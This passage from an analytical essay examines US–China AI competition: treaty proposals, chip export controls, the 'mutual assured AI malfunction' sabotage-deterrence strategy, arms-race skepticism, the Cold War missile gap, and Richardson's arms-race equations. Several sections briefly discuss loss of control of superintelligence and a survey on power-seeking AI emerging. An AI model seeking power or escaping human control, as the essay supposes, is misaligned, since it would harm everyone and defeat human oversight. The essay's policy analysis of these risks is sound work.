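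In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He welcomed the incident channel but wanted Washington to keep its controls on chip exports while it negotiated with Beijing. This position combines restraint with keeping the lead. Beijing has reason to object, since it would be accepting limits on AI while the United States continued to restrict its access to chips. Amodei could reply that American companies can safely slow down only if their lead is secure.

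The essay also announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to work on security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. Six weeks is about a fifth of the average seven-month American lead over China, but the delay would use up less of the lead than that because other American companies kept going. This also meant that it did little to slow the race. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The company's restraint was admirable, but its small effect is good evidence that one company cannot do much alone.

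### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, shows how strict a two-power agreement might have to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. Its aim is to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. The main terms are:

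- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need monitoring.
- Owners must keep clusters of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities, where inspectors can check their use.
- Governments must ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
- Members may act against dangerous AI projects elsewhere, first with measures such as sanctions and in extreme cases by sabotaging or destroying the hardware.

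The upper limit is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train a new frontier model by current methods. Unlike the September agreement, this limit would clearly restrain AI development.

The terms also make it difficult to start with only two powers. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so universities and medium-sized companies in dozens of countries own clusters above the limit. The coalition would soon need most governments to cooperate, or would have to coerce them. A strict limit therefore seems to require nearly universal agreement fairly quickly, whoever writes the first draft. A looser limit that covers only the largest training runs would suit a two-power deal much better.

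### Would a two-power deal last, and would it be fair?

Capri doubts that the two powers will agree on anything useful. He argued in February 2026 that both had put national advantage ahead of safety, and that the task fell to "middle powers" such as Canada, Japan and the larger European countries. The September agreement suggests he was a little too pessimistic about their willingness to talk, but neither government has accepted a limit on its own AI development. Middle powers could develop tests and common standards in the meantime. They could also help to enforce a limit, because the chip supply chain runs through several of them and through Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. That is a reason to include more than two parties from the beginning.

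A deal could also collapse if the relationship does. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but Trump's term ends in January 2029. Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027 unless the two leaders extended it. Analysts described the détente as fragile in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

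Channels between the two countries have failed under this kind of strain before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Either government may be most tempted to stop answering during a crisis, when an incident channel is most valuable.

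Supporters of the two-power approach can fairly reply that a UN agreement would depend on the same relationship. If Washington and Beijing fell out, other signatories could not make them keep a limit on AI. Bilateral arrangements can also survive periods of hostility, as the Cold War hotline did. One advantage of a UN body, however, is that its staff could keep collecting incident reports and running tests after the two governments had stopped talking, giving negotiators something to build on if talks resumed.

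The objection that other countries would have no say is harder to answer. Two governments might overlook harm to outsiders. They might also design limits that kept other countries permanently behind, and present those limits as safety measures. Supporters reply that outsiders would gain from almost any slowdown and could negotiate the other terms when they joined. The United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other governments won changes before signing it, including a promise of disarmament talks. More than half a century later, many of those governments complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

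## The case for keeping the lead

Under any AI agreement, whether between two powers or at the UN, the leading country would give up some of its advantage in return for promises. Many American officials and strategists think this is a bad bargain. They would rather stay ahead of China, and some believe a secure lead is also the best way to make AI safe.

### Why compete?

A leading country can often set the terms for everyone else. At the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which designed the postwar monetary system, the American plan largely prevailed over John Maynard Keynes's British one because the United States would be lending most of the money. A lead in AI might similarly let Washington decide which safety tests a model must pass. It would also let American negotiators offer to slow down in exchange for concessions, which China would have little reason to make if it were already ahead.

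Limits could also reward cheating. Suppose the United States and China both promised to halve the pace of AI progress, and China secretly carried on as before. China would gain half a month on the United States every month and erase a seven-month lead in 14 months. The Soviet Union cheated on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons by running a vast secret programme after it joined.

Delay has drawbacks even if everyone is honest. If AI eventually made the American economy 10% larger, getting there a year late would cost about $3 trillion. Delay could also weaken defence, because a country whose models are the first to find a flaw in its power grid's software can fix it before an enemy exploits it.

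A global regulator might also abuse its power. Inspectors with access to every large data centre could steal secrets, and officials who licensed models could favour some countries' companies. Russia and other authoritarian governments have used the wanted notices of Interpol, the international police organisation, to pursue political opponents abroad.

The argument about cheating is the most important of these, but it applies only to limits that nobody can check. China might not be able to hide a huge training programme for 14 months. Delay would do less harm than it seems, because hospitals and companies could keep adopting existing models while developers slowed their work on new ones. The danger of abuse is a much better reason to give an international agency narrow powers than to have no agency.

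### Washington's refusals at the United Nations

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He argued that sovereign nations would manage the technology better than international bureaucrats, and listed existential risk among the preoccupations he thought endangered progress.

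The United States was open to some cooperation with the UN on AI. A day before this refusal, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could help. But the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons later that year, and in February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

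On 22 September 2026, Trump gave economic and strategic reasons for rejecting a "globalist scheme". He said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and that whoever mastered AI first would win. He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he falsely calls a hoax (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The comparison is poor because even if climate scientists had been wrong, that wouldn't be evidence about AI. Some of the most alarming warnings about AI also come from people who make money by building it.

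Trump said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and lead "safely and responsibly", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that his government had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. The administration is willing to interfere with American companies itself, so its objection is mainly to foreign control. But Guterres's framework would give no international body control over AI, so the administration was also rejecting more than he had asked for.

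### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Supporters of an American lead disagree about its purpose. Most American policy aims at a general technological advantage over China, as Katzke and Futerman observed in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). A bolder group wants the United States to be the first to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The new programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as humans. Many researchers expect this to lead to superintelligence.

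In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think such a project would be disastrous. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's head of AI. They want countries to compete in making chips and drones and in using AI across the economy, while threatening to sabotage any rival that tries to monopolise superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed itself.

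The threat begins with a project that endangers other countries whether it succeeds or fails. If one state controlled a superintelligence, its rivals would be at its mercy. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The likeliest trigger is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival that saw it coming could respond with increasing force:

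- Spies read the developers' messages and watch their buildings.
- Saboteurs secretly corrupt the training run or make chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that expects such a response should not start the project, because it would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something its rivals would disable. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. They believe this standoff already exists and needs no treaty, but they want governments to agree on what each level of attack means, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections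 so that nobody mistakenly attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it first appears, because a country that races to superintelligence may lose only a data centre rather than its cities. If a project costs $300 billion and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it, a government that values sole control of superintelligence at more than $3 trillion would still go ahead. Deterring such a government therefore requires a background threat of wider war, which makes the strategy dangerous.

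It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. They add that war might become more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. But developers already use AI for much of their research, and there is no obvious point at which this becomes full recursive self-improvement, so a rival could easily act too early or too late.

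Better computer security could make matters worse. If developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, rivals would have only missiles to rely on, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call "a dangerously unstable situation". Deterrence of this kind is a form of restraint based on threats rather than promises. They do not count it as racing, since both sides would slow down if it worked.

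Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. But their own strategy requires each side to know what the other is building. If American spies could tell that a Chinese project was dangerous enough to sabotage, they could probably also tell that China had broken a treaty. The strategy therefore gives some unintended support for an agreement, although enforcing a treaty might also require detecting smaller violations.

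### Have chip controls kept the United States ahead?

The United States has tried to keep its lead mainly by denying China the best chips. American companies design most of them, and the factories that make them depend on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. For similar reasons, the US government has restricted sales of Americans' sensitive personal data to China. Hendrycks and his colleagues also favour strict chip controls, but mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, and they would like China to guard its own chips just as carefully.

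The controls have been inconsistent. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules, and in July it allowed the sales again. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If so, the sales might preserve the American lead in supplying chips while giving away the lead in developing AI.

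Critics who say the controls have failed rely on weak evidence. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 with training costs of about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, although its total spending was probably much higher. But DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its success is poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans rather than money. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. More research and patents do not necessarily mean more chips, and Huawei still makes only a small fraction of the computing power that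 Nvidia does.

The controls may have helped the United States keep its sevenfold advantage in compute. By a rough calculation, that advantage amounts to a lead of just over two years if compute keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year. Yet Chinese models trail by only about seven months, probably because Chinese developers can learn from American research and copy methods that already work.

The controls do not explain the whole lead in chips either, because American companies also invest far more. Still, compute may matter more in future than the small gap between models suggests. With equally good models, a country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many AI workers. If those workers did AI research, the gap between the models might start to grow. This is the best argument for the controls, but it depends on a forecast that a shortage of chips will limit AI research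 more than a shortage of ideas.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the usual assumptions behind a race for superintelligence and argue that these are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. In that case, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project succeeded. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of these conditions:

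- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States can hide the project. The size of the data centres makes this unlikely.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. The race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Even if the United States avoided war, it would still have to control a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces. To give a decisive advantage, the system's abilities would have to grow too quickly for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If the system were controlled, the company or agency in charge would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States, and could threaten the democracy that the system was meant to protect from dictatorship.

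Racing might still seem less dangerous than holding back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which the government considers just as bad. Given those estimates, it should build superintelligence. But an agreement that let each side check on the other might reduce the 20% risk to 5%, which would make holding back safer.

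They call this a trust dilemma, because each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and one point if both race, while a lone racer gets two and its rival nothing. A government should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The confidence it needs rises with the lone racer's payoff. If that payoff were nine points, the government would need to be more than 50% confident, and if it were more than ten, racing would always be better.

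So the argument works well against people who expect superintelligence to bring total dominance but also expect China to do nothing to stop it. It is less decisive against a government that is confident it could win alone and keep control, and nobody knows whether that confidence would be justified. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither argument gives the United States much reason to abandon a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race for superintelligence.

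### Is a lead worth weaker regulation?

Supporters of a general lead often want to protect it by regulating AI lightly. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers considerably, and getting ahead adds more to national security than weak oversight takes away.

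He doubts that leads last. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Ideas spread through published research, open models and employees who change jobs. Copying also gets cheaper. Matching GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

Events since then have been less favourable to Abiri's argument. The AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, so the gap had stopped closing. A country can also stay ahead for years without widening its lead if it keeps advancing while others copy it, as American companies have done since at least 2023. He does show that any particular advance soon spreads, which matters a great deal if the advance is dangerous.

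His argument that regulation would use up little of the lead is weaker. He points out that China regulates AI too, and that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for a Chinese security assessment. But six months is most of the American lead. He also notes that the US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and fixed deadlines. Better-designed regulation is evidently faster, but a 9.9-month review of each frontier model would still use up the whole lead if China had no similar rule. Incident reports, or tests that run while a model is still in development, would cause much less delay.

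Abiri's argument about security is stronger. An unsafe American model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon for use against Americans, and being ahead of China would not prevent that. Some rules can even protect a lead. Requiring developers to guard their models better against theft might slow them by a few weeks, but a stolen model could give away seven months of the lead. No rule would make theft impossible, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies could keep out the best state spies without crippling their own research.

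### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose a race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. The risk of losing is real, since at most one side can win, but by itself it is a weak reason for the leader to hold back, because a country that does not race can also fall behind. This objection becomes much stronger if China is not yet racing to superintelligence and American efforts would provoke it to start. Rendall and colleagues believe this, but others dispute it.

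They are more cautious about war than Katzke and Futerman. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, in which case they would have no reason to attack a rival's project before then. But a race could cause a war in other ways. Governments might let AI make nuclear decisions to save time, or misjudge which side was stronger. Tension over Taiwan and its chip factories could also worsen. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to start a preventive war, but winning the race is also worth less to the United States.

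Loss of control could be the worst outcome, and its probability is the hardest to estimate. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and his co-authors argue that a race makes catastrophe more likely, though they do not claim it is certain. Developers would take time and staff away from safety research, and rival countries would share less of it. This seems right even if the risk is small. But rivals can still share some safety information while racing. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it also wanted to avoid an accidental Soviet launch.

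Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to get ahead. He argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and his co-authors reply that China might attack first, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe.

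Using the lead for safety would also be difficult in practice. The United States as a whole is seven months ahead, but the leading American companies are much closer to each other than that. If one of them stopped for several months to make its model safe, another American company would overtake it. The government would have to make all of them slow down together, which would take much stricter regulation than Trump has been willing to accept.

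## The view that the arms race is exaggerated

The case for keeping the lead assumes that China is racing to take it. Some scholars doubt this, or doubt that the competition should be called an "arms race". They also think the term is harmful, because a government that believes it is in a race will act as if it is, and its rival will respond.

### Does AI competition fit the definition?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the AI arms race is exaggerated. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he starts from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7%. This wealth later made Britain and Germany militarily stronger. Scharre likewise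 expects the civilian uses of AI to matter more than its weapons in the long run.

Scharre then applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, two rivals of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. Scharre accepts that the United States and China are comparable rivals, but he finds that military spending on AI is too low to meet the test. One estimate put American spending on military AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In October 2025, he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still only about 1%.

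Recent budgets mostly support him. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3% of the $1.01 trillion US request for national defence. China's official military budget grew by about 7% in both 2025 and 2026, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but too slow for an arms race. The total US request for 2026 was 13% higher than the year before, or roughly 10% after inflation, which is close to Wallace's threshold. But it relied on a one-off sum that Congress had approved in July 2025, and most of the money was for other things, such as ships and missile defence. Trump has since called for $1.5 trillion in 2027. That increase would be far above the threshold, but Wallace's test requires two countries to be racing.

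Spending on AI alone has grown much faster. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is an average increase of 31% a year. Spending on most new technologies grows quickly at first, so this growth does not prove that there is an arms race.

However, a small share of the budget is not very reassuring. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. Anyone judging by total military spending would have missed the most important weapons programme of the century. Scharre's figures show that AI is not yet a heavy burden on defence budgets, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous the competition is.

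### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, makes a different criticism in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he says the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect artificial general intelligence soon, and that the government mainly wanted AI to modernise the economy. They thought the race to general intelligence was between American companies.

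Those companies had reasons to tell the story. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to Transformer, whose article draws on research by its author and Ó hÉigeartaigh. When OpenAI advised the Trump administration on AI policy, it mentioned China more than 30 times and even cited the rivalry as a reason to loosen copyright rules. But a company that profits from a warning may still be right, so China's behaviour is better evidence than the companies' motives.

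Chinese policy documents largely support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, does not mention general intelligence or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Published plans would leave out a secret programme, but the government has also not gathered the country's scarce chips into one project. This is stronger evidence, because a serious national attempt would probably require pooling the chips, which would be hard to hide.

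Other events fit his argument less well. Amadori and colleagues point to a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and to reports that Chinese AI leaders had been told to avoid travelling to the United States. Alibaba's chief executive has made general intelligence the company's main goal, and Moonshot AI's models are only months behind the best American ones. But Rendall and his co-authors note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for world domination.

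Ó hÉigeartaigh was probably right that China had no national race to superintelligence in 2025, and there is still no good public evidence of one. But "fiction" is too strong a word for the wider rivalry. China has aimed since 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and its companies are close enough to the frontier that the government could change course quickly.

The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that a race needs a finish line, such as the Moon in the space race. They expect competition in AI to continue indefinitely because, as Abiri also argued, each advance soon spreads. For example, OpenAI kept the methods behind its o1 model secret, but the release showed competitors that models that reason at length before answering were worth building, and DeepSeek soon matched it. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of copying its models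 through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Faster progress by one competitor may therefore speed up its rivals too.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. The United States kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, partly because manufacturing skill is harder to copy than software. A lead in AI might also last if AI could rapidly improve itself. They doubt it could, since research usually brings diminishing returns and developers would still need chips and electricity. If they are wrong, the race may have a finish line, and the dominance doctrine becomes much more plausible.

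They worry most about safety, but they also fear that talk of a race will create one by setting off a security dilemma. There is a hint of this in China. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month complained that this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. One remark is weak evidence, but there is a well-documented case from the Cold War.

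### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The forecasts for 1961 fell steadily as the year approached:

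| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Soviet long-range missiles expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 1,000 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies | 500, by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | US intelligence agencies | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 10–25 |

The Soviet Union had about four intercontinental ballistic missiles, so the forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States had dozens by the end of 1961, which meant the missile gap was in America's favour.

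The analysts had little evidence of how many missiles Soviet factories were building, so they had estimated how many the factories could build. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better one. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, perhaps partly out of self-interest. Satellite photographs eventually resolved the dispute over how many missiles the Soviets had.

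By then the mistake had already affected policy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his government kept building missiles after it learned that the Soviet Union had no lead. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union, which was actually behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then built long-range ones until it overtook the United States around 1970. Both countries had other reasons to arm, but the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead helped start the arms race.

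Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the test came in August 1949. So the missile gap is evidence of how much harm ignorance can do and how much good a reliable count can do, not evidence that fears of a rival are usually exaggerated. AI is harder to measure than a missile force, because a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the models inside can do. An international body that tested models and counted chips would therefore be useful even to people who think there is no race, since its findings might prove them right.

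### Do arms races lead to war?

Exaggerating a race matters more if races cause wars. In 1979, Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, and checked how quickly both sides' military spending had been growing beforehand. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82%), and in three of the other 71 (4%).

Much of this difference came from how Wallace counted wars. He treated each pair of enemies in a large war as a separate case, so the two world wars accounted for most of his wars. In 1983, the political scientist Paul Diehl combined these cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and about three-quarters of the wars had no such build-up before them.

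Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in 1997 by comparing both ways of measuring a build-up, with data up to 1993. She found that disputes were more likely to become wars if both sides had been arming quickly, but in later work she found little sign of this effect after 1945. Nuclear weapons are a likely reason, because they made war between great powers far more destructive.

All these studies started with disputes, so they could not show whether an arms race had prevented disputes by frightening both sides into caution. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead started with pairs of countries that saw each other as threatening competitors, whether or not they were in a dispute. They counted an arms race when both countries increased their military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for three years. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have armed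 disputes and to go to war, so the races did not seem to keep the peace on average.

The races may not have caused the wars, since hostility between rivals can lead to both. Suppose there are 100 very hostile pairs of rivals, 80 of which have an arms race, and 100 milder pairs, 20 of which have one. Half of the hostile pairs and a tenth of the milder pairs go to war, and racing does not change either rate. War would then follow 42 of the 100 arms races but only 18 of the 100 cases without one. Racing would appear to more than double the risk of war, although it had no effect.

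Studying only rivals reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some rivals are much more hostile to each other than others are. Governments also arm because they expect a war. Statisticians can adjust for past disputes or alliances, but not for everything leaders privately feared. The studies are decent evidence against the idea that arms races usually prevent war, but weak evidence that stopping one would prevent a war. The evidence is weaker still for AI, because the studies measured soldiers and military budgets, mostly from before computers existed.

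### Dangerous without being an arms race

Neither Scharre nor Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the competition is harmless. According to a summary from his think tank, CNAS (2019), Scharre argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that the real danger was belief in a race, which would make every country rush unsafe AI into use. This could happen even if military AI never took up more than 1% of any country's budget.

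He illustrates the danger of haste with the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its development was behind schedule, and its managers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000, that problem caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, but a race could easily make such pressure worse. Arbel and Tokson quote US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

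Scharre also fears what he calls an arms race in speed. If one army lets machines choose targets because they react faster, its enemy may have to do the same, even if both would prefer to leave people in charge. Stock markets have had a similar problem with automated trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can halt a war in this way. Scharre thinks fighting at such speeds is probably decades away, which leaves time for governments to agree on limits. But once one side has gained an advantage from speed, it will be reluctant to give it up.

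Others use the term "arms race" more loosely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes arms race dynamics as "already observable", and notes that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are exchanging military knowledge and that AI tested in battle is spreading. None of this would meet Wallace's test, but a government deciding whether to restrain military AI should care more about accidents and escalation than about whether that test is met.

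Many specialists also worry about competitive pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own over several rounds. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. They gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with two other risks for the highest rating, and a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before. They put the chance at about 7% if practical, affordable safety measures were adopted, one of the largest reductions for any risk. This suggests that the experts thought much of the danger was avoidable, although they may have had different measures in mind.

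These percentages are less alarming than they look. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused. The experts who chose to answer the survey may be unusually worried about AI risk, and they rated only the risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

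Expert opinion is most useful here for identifying dangers that deserve attention and roughly comparing them. It cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is, because there is no record of similar cases to check the estimates against. The analysts who predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles were also experts, and their estimates became accurate only when they had photographs. This survey also cannot settle whether states are in an arms race, because its definition of competitive dynamics included races between companies.

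## Formal models of when a race runs out of control

Mathematical models help to show what determines whether a rivalry settles down or keeps escalating, though they cannot predict which will happen. In some models, states react to each other almost automatically, while in others each state chooses the best reply to what it expects its rival to do.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker who began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has two:

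dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the quantity of arms that country A has, y is the quantity that country B has, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these change. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains the terms on the right:

- The terms ky and lx are each country's reaction to its rival's arms. If k is 0.9, every unit that B has leads A to add 0.9 units per period.
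- The terms −ax and −by are fatigue. The more arms a country has, the more they exhaust it, and the more slowly it adds to them.
- The constants g and h are grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its rival has nothing.

The race settles if ab is greater than kl, which means that fatigue outweighs reaction. If kl is greater than ab and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

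Suppose a, b, g and h all equal 1 and both countries start with no arms. If k and l are 0.9, each country builds up to 10 units and stops, because a reaction of 9 plus a grievance of 1 balances a fatigue of 10. If k and l are 1.1, reaction always exceeds fatigue, and each country's arms eventually double about every seven periods.

| Periods since the start | Arms of each country if k = l = 0.9 | Arms of each country if k = l = 1.1 |
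|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

After three periods, an observer would struggle to tell the runaway race from the stable one, so rapid growth in the early years of a rivalry is weak evidence that it is out of control. A stable race can also settle at a high level. If k and l were 0.99, the two sides would level off at 100 units each instead of 10.

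To stop a runaway race for good, restraint has to weaken countries' reactions to each other, perhaps by building trust, or strengthen fatigue by making arming more expensive, perhaps through government taxes or licences. If k and l are 1.1 and each country has 100 units, a treaty that halved both stocks but changed nothing else would set the race back by only about six periods. Settling grievances would slow the start of a race but not the later doubling.

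One country can sometimes stop a runaway race alone. If B reduced its reaction from 1.1 to 0.9 while A kept reacting at 1.1, kl would be 0.99 and the race would settle, but only at about 200 units each. If B reduced its reaction to 0.5, both countries would end up with fewer than five units. In either case B would have less than A, and might refuse to reduce its reaction for that reason. Richardson's equations don't model that decision. He said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

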